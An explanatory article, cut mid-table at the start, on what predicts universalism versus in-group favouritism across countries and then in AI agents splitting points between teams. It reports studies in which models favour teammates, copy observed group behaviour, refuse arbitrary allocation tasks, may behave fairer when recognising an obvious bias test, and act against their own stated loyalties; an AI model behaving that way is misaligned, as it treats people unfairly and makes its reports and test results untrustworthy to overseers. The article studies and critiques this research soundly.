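|---|---|---|
| Ancestors' reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 (p = 0.09) | 0.42 |

The researchers tested each condition separately, so the same countries could be producing all three correlations. For example, China, Iran, Egypt and Vietnam are among the ten lowest-scoring countries, and all four have a long history of irrigation, few Christians and little experience of democracy. Conditions that overlap this much are very hard to separate with only 60 countries, so comparisons within countries are more useful.

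### Irrigation

Thomas Talhelm and colleagues argued in 2014 that people in the rice-growing parts of China are more group-minded than people in the wheat-growing parts because of how rice is farmed. Farmers with flooded rice paddies share canals with their neighbours and must agree on who gets water when and who repairs the banks, while farmers who rely on rain can plant and harvest without consulting anyone. Johannes Buggle later made a similar argument about irrigation in general, and Cappelen and colleagues use his data.

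A correlation of −0.33 means that a country one standard deviation more reliant on irrigation scores about 1.3 points lower. Controlling for income hardly changes the correlation, which implies that irrigation is only weakly related to income (about −0.15). The result for kinship tightness depends much more on that control. But irrigation is most common in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, where countries share many other traits. Iraq and the Philippines are also exceptions, since they have old irrigation traditions but are among the 15 highest-scoring countries.

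China's rice and wheat regions differ in climate and history as well as crops. In 2024 Talhelm and Xiawei Dong published a better comparison, between two state farms in northern China. The government had assigned people to the farms more or less at random, and those on the rice farm favoured a friend over a stranger more than those on the wheat farm did. Climate and ancestry are unlikely to explain this, but with only two farms, any other difference between them could. The Global Universalism Survey recorded where in each country respondents lived, so researchers could also use it to test whether people in China's rice provinces split money less evenly.

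### Herding

Transhumant herders move their animals between seasonal pastures. Their herds are easy to steal, and on the move they are often beyond the reach of courts and police, so they rely mainly on relatives for protection. Le Rossignol and Lowes (2025) argue in *In-Group – Out-Group Trust* that this way of life led people to trust their own group and be wary of outsiders. They expect the effect to be strongest where herders often met other herders, who wanted the same grass and water. Farmers were less of a threat because they could let herds graze on crop stubble in exchange for manure.

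The index is the share of a group's food that came from herding, or zero if the group lived in permanent settlements. A nomadic group that got 60 percent of its food from herding camels would score 0.6. Across 104 countries, an ancestral score one standard deviation higher is associated with a trust gap 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations wider, depending on the controls.

Le Rossignol and Lowes also compared 61,719 people with others in the same country whose ethnic groups had different histories. The trust gap averages 1.10 points, and moving from 0 to 1 on the herding index widens it by 0.23. That is as much as if seven in ten people lowered their trust in one of the three out-groups by one step, such as from "somewhat" to "not very much". People from herding groups trusted relatives and neighbours more and outsiders less, but were no less likely to trust people in general. The pattern also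 appears among the children of immigrants.

Perhaps only peoples who were already close-knit could survive as herders. To address this, the researchers use an instrumental variable, something that affects trust only through how much people herd. Their instrument is how well the local climate and soil suit seasonal herding compared with farming. Five of the six resulting estimates lie between 0.31 and 0.38, and the other is 0.62.

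These estimates have two weaknesses. Dry grassland could affect trust by keeping people poor or governments weak, not only through herding. The instrument also doesn't predict herding very strongly. Its F-statistic, which measures that strength, ranges from 5.9 to 10, and economists usually want at least 10 because weak instruments can produce misleading estimates.

The evidence on migration routes is more persuasive. Le Rossignol and Lowes digitised 2,013 historical routes and found that the link between herding and the trust gap is stronger where the routes were flatter. Flat routes crossed more ethnic boundaries, so herders on them met more rivals. Poverty or a dry climate would not obviously produce this pattern. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, the new border obstructed old routes, and conflict along them rose sharply. This fits the researchers' account of rival herders who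 relied on grazing agreements, although it is evidence about conflict rather than trust.

Lowes and Le Rossignol (2022) called an earlier version of the study *Ancestral Livelihoods and Moral Universalism*. The new title is more accurate, because the study measures trust, not altruism. To find out whether herding also affects altruism, researchers could match respondents in the Global Universalism Survey to historical herding groups by interview language.

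### Christianity

Cappelen and colleagues compared three conditions with the splits, and the share of Christians had the strongest correlation. They link this correlation to the medieval Church's marriage rules, which may have broken up clans. Missionaries could also have changed people's attitudes more directly. Le Rossignol and Lowes cite Augustin Bergeron's finding that exposure to Christian missions reduced in-group favouritism by improving people's views of outsiders.

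The country scores don't fit the marriage explanation well. If centuries under the Western Church made people more universalist, Western Europe should have the highest scores. But Germany and France score well below Zambia and Zimbabwe, where Christianity spread much later. Top-scoring Ethiopia has an ancient church, but it developed outside the Western Church. Two mostly Muslim countries, Morocco and Senegal, are in the top ten, while mostly Christian Uganda is near the bottom.

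A correlation between countries also doesn't show that Christians are more universalist than other people. The table gives invented scores for two countries.

| | Share of Christians | Christians' average score | Everyone else's average score | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 40 | 44 | 40.4 |
| Country B | 10% | 32 | 36 | 35.6 |

Country A could have more Christians and a higher average score than Country B even if Christians score 4 points lower than non-Christians in both countries. This could happen if something else, such as a younger population, raised everyone's score in Country A. The example is realistic because people with a religion do score slightly lower than nonreligious people in the same country.

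Even if Christians scored higher than their neighbours, their religion might not be the reason. Missionaries did not choose their destinations at random, and people who were already open to outsiders may have converted sooner. Researchers could learn more by comparing places near old mission stations with similar places where missionaries had planned to settle but never did.

### Markets

A trader who is honest only with relatives will soon lose other customers. Where people often trade with strangers, parents therefore have a reason to teach their children to be fair to everyone. Montesquieu made a similar argument in the eighteenth century, claiming that commerce softens barbaric customs.

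In the best-known test, published in 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games in 15 societies, many of them small communities of foragers, herders or farmers. People offered more money to an anonymous partner in communities that bought more of their food instead of producing it. But the partner came from the player's own community, and nobody made a separate offer to a friend, so higher offers could reflect greater generosity towards everyone. People who belonged to a world religion also offered more. The researchers tried to separate the effects of markets and religion statistically, but this is difficult when traders and missionaries reach remote communities together.

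Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same link in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies, using an existing catalogue of 2,564 story motifs. He measured how many of 30 ideas related to trade and money appeared in each society's stories, and how common universalist ideas such as justice and tolerance were relative to group-based ones such as family and obedience. Societies one standard deviation higher on the market measure were, on average, 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.52), after controls for continent and the number of motifs.

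The link between market ideas and universalism remained when Enke compared societies within the same modern country, and even neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart, so broad differences in climate or colonial history are unlikely to explain it. General modernisation is also an unlikely explanation, because ideas about schools and teachers, which would also reflect modernisation, were associated with less universalism.

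The measure does not account for context, so a tale about a greedy merchant who corrupts a judge could count towards both markets and universalism. Universalist societies may also attract more trade. To isolate the effect of markets, Enke uses a society's proximity to historical trade routes and the variety of its local ecology as instruments, since varied land gives neighbours different goods to exchange. He calls the evidence for a causal effect tentative.

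Trade routes are a questionable instrument here because merchants carry stories as well as goods. People near a caravan route might repeat travellers' tales about money and justice even if trade hasn't changed how they treat strangers.

The Global Universalism Survey also complicates the argument. People in rich countries and large cities buy nearly everything from strangers, but neither group reliably scores higher on universalism. Markets, like good courts, may make people trust strangers more without making them care about strangers as much as friends.

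### Democracy across age groups

Democracy could weaken divisions between groups because everyone takes part in choosing the same leaders. Rawls held that fair institutions create obligations towards compatriots but not foreigners, which suggests that democracy should raise the domestic score more than the foreign one.

Cappelen and colleagues tested the effect of democracy in two ways. The first compares age groups within countries. For each person, they averaged their country's yearly democracy score, which runs from 0 to 10, over that person's lifetime. They then estimated

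universalism = β × lifetime democracy + level for country + level for age + error

The level for country removes anything that affects all ages there equally, such as a long history of irrigation. The level for age removes age differences that are the same in every country. The estimate of β therefore depends on whether the gap between young and old is larger where young people have spent more of their lives under democracy than older people have. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The invented countries below show how it works.

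| | Lifetime democracy, age 30 | Lifetime democracy, age 60 | Universalism, age 30 | Universalism, age 60 | Difference in universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fully democratic | 10 | 10 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 2.4 |
| Fully democratic for the last 30 years only | 10 | 5 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 4.3 |

In the country that was always democratic, both age groups experienced the same amount of democracy, so democracy can't explain the 2.4-point difference between them. In the other country, the difference is 1.9 points larger, and the younger group has 5 more points of lifetime democracy than the older group. Dividing 1.9 by 5 gives a β of 0.38.

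In the survey, β is also 0.38, with a standard error of 0.10, and controlling for average income over a person's lifetime does not change it. If we take the estimate as causal, a lifetime under full democracy instead of none raises universalism by 10 × 0.38 = 3.8 points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.8 to 5.8), which means giving the stranger $38 more out of $1,000. This is nearly one standard deviation of the differences between countries, but only about a quarter of the spread within them. Few people's experience of democracy differs by the full 10 points, so the effect would usually be smaller.

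Democracy often arrives with other changes, such as freer media, more foreign travel or the end of a war, which could affect young people more than old people. Universalist young people may also help bring democracy about. The design can't separate these explanations from an effect of democracy itself.

The standard error is also probably too small. The researchers treat each age group in each country as independent evidence, but 40-year-old and 41-year-old Poles lived through the same transition and nearly all the same national events. A safer method would allow errors to be correlated within each country. If this doubled the standard error to 0.20, the confidence interval for β would run from −0.01 to 0.77 and include zero.

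Cappelen and colleagues call their evidence on democracy tentative. They did not preregister the analysis of age groups, and only its result loses statistical significance in the uncorrected data.

*Cohort Effects of Democratization on Diffuse Regime Support and Emancipative Values* (Chavez, 2026), a self-published working paper, compares birth cohorts to study whether growing up under democracy has lasting effects. It finds no evidence that doing so increases support for the political system. Cohorts seemed to differ in emancipative values, which emphasise personal freedom and equal opportunity, but the design could not attribute this to growing up under democracy. Neither outcome is universalism, but the same difficulty in attributing cohort differences to democracy could affect the universalism estimate.

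### Democracy among migrants

The second test compares migrants who live in the same country but were born in different ones. If democracy has a lasting effect, migrants from more democratic countries should score higher. Among the survey's 2,741 first-generation migrants, each extra point of democracy in the country of origin is associated with a domestic score 0.46 points higher (standard error 0.15), after controlling for demographics and the origin country's income and climate. For the foreign score, the estimate is 0.06 (standard error 0.20), which is not statistically significant.

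This is what Rawls's argument predicts, but the two estimates are less than two standard errors apart, so chance could explain the difference. The foreign question may also be a poor measure of migrants' favouritism towards compatriots. Migrants split money between someone from the country where they now live and someone from anywhere in the world. A Syrian in Germany might see the German as the more distant person, and might picture a Syrian as the other recipient.

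The survey did not record when people migrated, so someone who left a dictatorship at age 2 counts the same as someone who left at 50. People who leave dictatorships may also differ from those who stay. Democratic countries may have looser kinship or more Christians, and the researchers did not control for either. Comparing age groups within a country avoids this last problem, because kinship and religion usually change more slowly than governments. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement on domestic universalism is more convincing than either result alone.

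### How well each cause is identified

A cause is well identified if the design rules out most other explanations for the result. The table lists the best available comparison for each cause.

| Possible cause | Best comparison | What researchers measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Rice and wheat farms with near-random assignment | Favouring a friend over a stranger | Only two farms |
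| Herding | Ethnic groups in the same country, with flatter or steeper routes | Trust gap | No evidence on altruism |
| Christianity | Countries with more or fewer Christians | Money splits | Countries differ in many other ways |
| Markets | Neighbouring pre-industrial societies | Ideas in folklore | Stories may spread through trade |
| Democracy | Age groups in the same country, and migrants | Money splits | The age-group result depends on corrected answers |

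Christianity correlates most strongly with the splits, but the research design behind that finding is the weakest. The evidence for herding is the most consistent, drawing on several datasets and a specific prediction about routes, but it covers only trust. Democracy is the only one of the five explanations that researchers have tested within countries using the survey's splits, and the result is too fragile to treat as established.

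The migrant comparison suggested earlier for kinship could also help separate the causes. The survey's migrants come from 151 countries, far more than the 60 in the main comparison. Researchers could test democracy, kinship, irrigation and the share of Christians in the country of origin together to see which still predict how people split money once the others are held constant.

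## What language models do when given the split task

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in response to instructions called a prompt. Researchers can put a split question in the prompt and score the answer, but the meaning of the score depends on the purpose of the study. Some researchers ask the model to imitate people from a certain country or party to predict what those people would do. Others study how the model itself treats group members and strangers when it acts as an agent, making decisions that affect others.

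In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models imitate invented Americans. They gave the models long life stories of these people and had them play dictator games with Democrats and Republicans. In a human experiment published in 2015, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. With the life stories, Qwen-2.5 72B produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73. The researchers chose models that had only learned to continue text, because the later training that produces a helpful assistant makes a model write in one voice instead of many. A close match shows that the model has learned how partisans behave, but not that it favours either party.

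### Ten rounds in two teams

To study a model's own favouritism, researchers have to assign it to a group without giving it a person to imitate. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) did this with fifteen OpenAI models and three Anthropic Claude models. Each "society" usually had eight agents in two teams with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Each agent's log recorded what it had given, what it had received and from whom, and which team everyone was on.

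Each agent then made a series of single decisions, with no memory of its other test answers. Some prompts included the log and some left it out, and some showed the team names while others hid them. Favouritism is the number of points for the teammate minus the number for the outsider. By comparing prompts that differed in one respect, Chen calculated two quantities:

label effect = favouritism with team names − favouritism without them (no log in either case)

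history effect = favouritism with team names and the log − favouritism with team names only

Chen measured both effects in a bystander version and a stake version of the task.

### Converting the gap to a universalism score

In the bystander version, the two recipients share all ten points. If the gap between them is g, the outsider gets (10 − g) / 2 points, so

universalism score = 50 − 5g

A gap of 6 means 8 points for the teammate and 2 for the outsider, which gives a score of 20. The last column of the table shows the result of applying this formula to the label effect, assuming that an agent with no log and no team names favours nobody on average. That assumption is reasonable because such an agent can't tell who its teammates are.

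| Model | Label effect, bystander | Label effect, stake | History effect, bystander | History effect, stake | Score with label only, bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 4.76 | 26 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 | 2 |
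| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 50 |

People who heard the ordinary wording in the Global Universalism Survey gave the more distant person about 37 percent. On the same scale, GPT-4.1 favours its group about as much as people in China and India do, and Terra favours its group more than people in any surveyed country do. But the survey asked about relatives, friends and neighbours, whereas the agents shared only a name with their teammates. A national average also combines answers from about a thousand people who disagree with one another, while a model's average comes from asking one system repeatedly.

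The better human comparison is with minimal-group experiments, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced around 1970. He sorted people into groups for trivial reasons and found that they still gave more to their own group. *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (2020) offers another useful design. Participants divided 100 points between themselves and a member of their own group, between themselves and a member of another group, and between members of the two groups. The same people therefore answered both stake and bystander questions about the same groups.

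### What changes when the agent can keep points

Terra's label effect falls from 9.57 to 2.25 when the model can keep points. The effect falls by about 2 to 7 points in all twelve models whose bystander label effect is above 3. Chen concludes that earlier studies found a large effect of a bare label mostly because they used tasks in which the giver lost nothing.

That conclusion is too strong, because the gap also shrinks when an agent keeps more for itself, as it did for Paul in the dictator games. Without a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. In the stake version the score is

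universalism score = 50 × (1 − gap / points given away)

and a gap of 2.25 is compatible with very different scores.

| Points kept | Points to teammate | Points to outsider | Universalism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 7.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Chen reports the points kept only as a range across models, so Terra's score may have barely moved or risen from 2 to as much as 33. In a separate test of the prompt's wording, the agent kept about four points. The gap between the other two shares was about 2.6, so the teammate got about 4.3 of the remaining six points and the outsider about 1.7. That gives a score of 28, well short of an even split, though Chen describes the division as almost even.

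The same test supports a weaker version of Chen's claim. In the bystander version, more than half of the answers gave one recipient everything, but none did when the agent could keep points. However, part of that drop came from wording alone. When Chen deleted the sentence saying that the agent receives nothing either way, without adding an option to keep points, the share of such answers fell to 25 percent.

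The history effect also needs careful interpretation. In the bystander version, Terra's label effect was 9.57, so the history effect could add at most 0.43, which it did. Chen therefore treats its small size as a ceiling effect. In the stake version, the label and history effects add up to 10, so Terra gave its teammate every point and kept none. If it had previously kept 7.75 points and given the outsider nothing, its universalism score was 0 both before and after, and the history only made it more generous to its teammate. The history effect of 7.75 therefore doesn't measure how much less universalist Terra became. Terra did end up with a score of 0, even though it could have kept the points it gave away.

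History also affected how agents treated newcomers. Chen added a line to the log telling the agents that two new agents had joined, one on each team, and had not yet interacted with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini favoured the newcomer on its own team by 3.49 points more with a history than without one, and 13 of the 15 OpenAI models showed some increase. These agents evidently carried something over from teammates they knew to a stranger with the same label.

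Team names matter less when the candidates are familiar, because an agent with a log can work out who belongs to which team. Favouritism often persisted when Chen hid the team names but left the agents' names visible, though it fell to almost nothing on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the candidates were also given new names. Hiding group labels at the end of an experiment is therefore a poor way to test for lasting group loyalty, because the agent may still recognise individuals.

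### Scripted histories

In live play, an agent's history depends partly on its own choices, so Chen also scripted histories by hand to control exactly what conduct the agents saw. The table shows favouritism in the stake version, with the team names hidden at the moment of decision. In the last script, each team generally favours itself, but this teammate has been stingy towards the agent and this outsider has been generous.

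| Model | Each team favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own team favours the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
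| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism was close to zero after a history of even splits, and it reversed in all eighteen models when the agent's own team had favoured the other side. This is the study's strongest evidence against a fixed tendency to favour one's own group, which should have left some favouritism in both cases. A change in generosity alone can't explain the reversal, because it can widen or narrow the gap between the groups but can't change which group is favoured.

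Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of Tajfel's experiments, so an agent on the Blue team may be reproducing the published result. Imitation would then be hard to distinguish from disposition, because the model would be playing a human participant without being asked to. But the reversal is evidence against this explanation because, as Chen points out, a model reproducing the textbook result would not favour the other team after seeing its own team do so.

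Chen explains the results as conformity, meaning that agents copy the conduct they have observed in their group. Repayment would explain many of them equally well. Each line of the log describes a split that the agent either made or received from. When a team favours its own members, the log shows each agent that its teammates were generous to it, so an agent that favours them may be repaying them, copying them, or both.

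Two further scripts help to separate these explanations. One showed the agent only its own past splits, which favoured its team, and the other showed it only what everyone else had done. GPT-4.1 mini showed favouritism of 5.07 after seeing only its own record, when it had no gifts to repay. It also sided with the stingy teammate over the generous outsider, which repayment can't explain. Conformity fits GPT-4.1 mini's results well. Astra's favouritism was 0.23 after seeing only its own record and 4.96 after seeing only everyone else's, and it strongly preferred the generous outsider. An agent that only repaid individuals would produce nearly the same results as Astra.

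### What an even split shows

Astra divided the points equally in 590 of its 592 answers during live play. Chen calls it "a pure conformist" that kept dividing them equally because it opened every game with an equal split and then encountered only equal splits. On this view, its score of 50 reflects the splits it encountered, and it would favor one side in a population that already did.

Another of Chen's experiments suggests a more favourable reading. The other team excluded, blamed and robbed Astra's team for five rounds. Astra then did not treat the agents it knew alike, but it still divided points equally between strangers from the two teams, however severe the attack, as we would expect if it repays individuals and gives no weight to a team name. Universalism concerns how someone treats a stranger, so a person who rewards a generous acquaintance can still be a universalist. Asking Astra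 about newcomers after a scripted history of favouritism would test the two readings more directly.

Even on the favourable reading, an equal split between Blue and Gold (a score of 50) is weak evidence of universalism in general. As in the American splits, halving is an easy default when nothing separates the recipients, and a random team name may be no reason to favour anyone. The same model could still favour its user's compatriots, English speakers, or other agents from the same company. A score of 2 with arbitrary labels, however, is good evidence of favouritism in that task.

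Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own team even after seeing each team favour itself, so it did not just copy what it saw. But it gave outsiders 3.23 points more than teammates when its own team had favoured outsiders. An agent that always gave both recipients equal altruism weights would have split evenly in both cases. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. It is equally possible that Anthropic's training discourages visible bias towards a group, and that favouring outsiders doesn't look biased in the same way.

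The models' stated loyalties did not reliably predict their choices. After the other team attacked, Astra's stated attachment to its own team rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to 6, but it treated unfamiliar teammates no better. Chen also let agents under attack give up three points to join a neutral third team. Every Astra agent did so, although none had said it would leave when asked. Questionnaires designed for people may therefore be even harder to interpret when a language model fills them in.

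### How much the wording matters

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave language models the instructions from human dictator games. They used several neutral rewordings and different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the task). Chen cites the study as evidence that models' gifts cluster around half and depend on phrasing.

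Chen found a similar sensitivity with four wordings of the split prompt. In the bystander version, the label effect changed by 3 to 5 points between wordings. Writing "team" instead of "group" raised it to the maximum of 10 for GPT-5.4 and Terra. In the stake version, a plain-prose prompt cut GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. Nine of the stronger OpenAI models kept a history effect above 2 under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine.

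How the prompt is written matters more than the sample size. Chen's agents made about 3.3 million model calls, but agents in one society share a history, so each society counts as one observation, and most comparisons use only four to eight societies. That is enough to detect large effects, such as GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.95 to 4.59. But the interval covers only the variation between runs of the same prompt, and the plain-prose version of the prompt produced a result far outside it.

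Mentioning wealth in the prompt also changed the answers. In an experiment with rich and poor teams, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own team by 6.7 points when the prompt left out everyone's wealth and by 4.0 points when the prompt included it. Chen reports that showing wealth reduced favouritism even when all the amounts were equal. The usual instruction to assume that both recipients are equally well off could therefore make a model look more universalist.

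Fifteen of the eighteen models come from OpenAI, and Chen often treats them as independent cases when testing whether an effect is general. They probably share training data and methods, so they are closer to the related societies in Galton's problem than to fifteen independent cases. Chen repeated only six tests on the Claude models. Chen, the sole author, also designed the prompts, wrote the histories and analysed the results, so the scripted reversals in particular deserve replication by someone else with new prompts.

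### Where other experiments agree and disagree

Other recent studies also find that labels can produce favouritism, but they disagree about why. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns on six smaller open models. The agents belonged to invented groups called Kappa and Tilon. Each turn, one agent chose an action towards another, such as a compliment, cooperation or criticism, and each action changed a "trust" score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount. When the agents could see the labels, trust in their own group ended between 0.014 and 0.100 higher than trust in the other. When they couldn't, the gap was below 0.008 on every model. These trust scores are a running total of past actions, so they don't measure the kind of belief that trust points do.

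Lee concludes that visible labels cause the bias, whereas Chen attributes most of it to history. The two results are compatible. Lee's agents saw labels and accumulated trust scores together, so a small initial preference could grow and feed back into later choices. Unlike Lee's design, Chen's can separate the initial preference from its later growth.

Chen's description of Lee's work is harder to reconcile with the original. Chen says Lee interpreted favouritism that persists after group labels are hidden as a bias that audits miss, but Lee found no favouritism when labels were hidden. Lee criticises audits that count agents' compliments and criticisms without checking who receives them. Lee hid the labels from the start, so no favouritism between groups could develop, whereas Chen hid them only after ten rounds in which agents had learned who belonged to which group.

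Lee also limited how often agents could use the most valuable friendly actions. The trust gap did not grow on any model, and the averages were lower on all six. This resembles the drop in Chen's stake version and calls for the same caution, because fewer generous acts leave less room for a gap between groups. Chen reports that another study by Lee found favouritism in a single allocation where the agent gave up nothing, and that the effects were stronger for agents in a minority, as in Chen's own data.

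Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented personalities and let two other agents suggest answers to a question. An agent that had first answered correctly was more likely to switch to a wrong answer if an agent with a similar personality suggested it. Removing the personality descriptions nearly eliminated this bias. The experiment is closer to a test of trust than of altruism, since nobody gains or loses anything. It doesn't show that the same agents would divide money unevenly.

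*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide resources between members of arbitrary groups. When the groups were named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in the classic human experiments, the model refused 14.4 percent of the time if the prompt didn't name the study and 23.8 percent if it did. When the groups were formed by a fictional coin flip, naming the study instead reduced refusals from 19.4 to 10.0 percent. When the model did answer, it showed modest favouritism.

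Refusals make a model's average favouritism hard to interpret. If a model refuses 23.8 percent of the time and would have split evenly in all those cases, its true average is about a quarter lower than the average of its answers. If it refuses mainly when it would otherwise have favoured its own group, its true average is higher. Researchers who drop refusals without reporting them hide this uncertainty.

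The sharpest disagreement is over whether the bias is built in. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents choose repeatedly from 13 ways of dividing points between two others, keeping nothing themselves. In one version, the first option gave the group member 18 points and the outsider 6, and the seventh gave each of them 12. The agents' average choice was 4.17, equivalent to a universalism score of about 38. The lowest possible score was 25, so this result isn't directly comparable with Terra's score of 2.

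In another version, favouring the group member took roughly twice as many points from the outsider as it gave the member. The average choice was close to the fifth option, where the member gains 4 points and the outsider loses 5. An ordinary split can't reveal this willingness to reduce the total to put one's own group ahead, because its total is fixed.

Chen's scripted histories count against Wang and colleagues' claim that the bias is intrinsic to the agents, since an intrinsic bias should not disappear after a series of even splits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agents also kept memories of earlier trials and their favouritism grew over time, so history may have produced some of the bias they attribute to the group boundary. But Chen's bystander results show that a label can have a large effect before any history exists, at least on many OpenAI models.

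When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism vanished. The average choice in the first version of the task rose to 6.72, a score of about 49. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when they believe a human is involved. The agents might also have recognised an obvious test of bias against people. Wang's agents had no points of their own at stake in either case, and Chen's societies contained no humans. Neither study therefore shows whether an agent would still treat humans and other agents alike if it could lose points of its own or had received favours from its own side.

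## Scoring whether an AI agent's cooperation is universal or group-bounded

An agent that splits points evenly between two arbitrary teams may still favour other agents from its own company once it has something to lose. To find out, a tester has to choose groups that matter to the agent, make favouritism reduce the agent's own payoff, and check that the result holds across different prompts. Researchers have tried several of the steps below with arbitrary teams. The others, including a test in which two partners gain by making an absent party lose, are untested proposals.

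The tester should examine the agent with the standing instructions, tools and memory it will have in use, because any of these can change its choices. Most published results, including Chen's, come from models that received only a text prompt. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, concludes that systematic methods for testing agents are still largely lacking.

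### Choosing the group and the stranger

An AI agent can belong to several groups at once. In the table, an operator is the business that deploys the agent.

| In-group | Stranger | Tried in the studies described so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the same arbitrary team | An agent on the other team | Yes |
| Copies of the same model | An agent that runs on another company's model | No |
| Agents that work for the same operator | An agent that works for a different operator | No |
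| The agent's own user | A person the agent does not serve | No |
| AI agents in general | A human | Only in a bystander version |

The tester should change one membership at a time. If the partner is a copy of the same model and also works for the same operator, a low score doesn't show which membership matters. To separate the two, the tester can have the agent split points between a copy of itself at a rival operator and a different model at its own operator.

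The stranger should be a clear non-member, such as "an agent that runs on a different model". "A random agent" might be a copy, and the score understates favouritism when the stranger may belong to the group.

When the in-group is the agent's own user, some favouritism is part of the job. An agent negotiating a price should try to get its user a good one, much as a lawyer puts the client first. A low score is therefore not necessarily a fault, and the tester needs cases in which favouring the user would clearly be wrong. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments may take the best free slot for its user, but it shouldn't cancel another patient's appointment to get a better one.

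### Costs and shared history

Each agent should do both a bystander version and a stake version, because an agent that favours its own group when it has nothing to lose may stop when it has to give something up. Chen has tried both, but with points that were of little use to the agents. A tester could instead use computing credits that the agent needs for its user's task. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) used a similar setting, in which teams of agents analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Splitting such credits between an insider and an outsider is still a proposal.

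An even split, which scores 50, may reflect a habit of choosing the middle option. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), models could choose a selfish, a balanced or a generous option, and every model always chose the balanced one. To measure this habit, the tester can also ask the agent to split points between two strangers when an equal split wastes some of them, as Enke and colleagues did with Americans.

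The agent should make each kind of split first without a shared history and then with one, because history changes both how much agents give and who receives it. With a history, all but two of Chen's OpenAI models kept at most 2.8 of their ten points, less than any of them had kept without one. A single short history could make a model look impartial if its favouritism develops slowly. Two of the GPT-5.6 models reached their maximum favouritism after only two rounds, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more partial after ten to twenty.

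The tester should script these histories so that the agent's own choices don't shape them. In one history everyone should split evenly, and in another each group should favour its own members. The recipients in the scored decision should be newcomers, so that the agent has no favours to repay. Chen tried scripts and newcomers separately, but combining them is a proposal.

### Varying the prompt and reporting the spread

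Small changes to a prompt can alter many answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, then reversed the order of the answer options. This should make no difference, but Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28 percent of the racism questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19 percent of the sexism questions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed fewer answers, and most models kept at least three-quarters of their original ones.

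Averaging can hide an order effect. Suppose an agent always gives seven of its ten points to whoever the prompt mentions first. It scores 30 when the partner comes first and 70 when the stranger does, so it averages 50, the same as an agent that always splits evenly. The two agents differ only in the spread of their scores. The tester should therefore swap the order of the recipients and the names of the groups, and publish the results for each version.

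An agent's cooperation can also vary with language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play repeated cooperation games in English and Vietnamese. Changing the language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model. All three models are now old, but an agent that serves people in several languages needs a score in each.

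The same article shows why testers should publish their full prompts. It calls option A defection, but its payoff table gives each player 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. That makes A the cooperative choice unless the numbers are penalties. The comparison between languages holds either way, but a reader who reverses the labels would mistake selfish models for cooperative ones.

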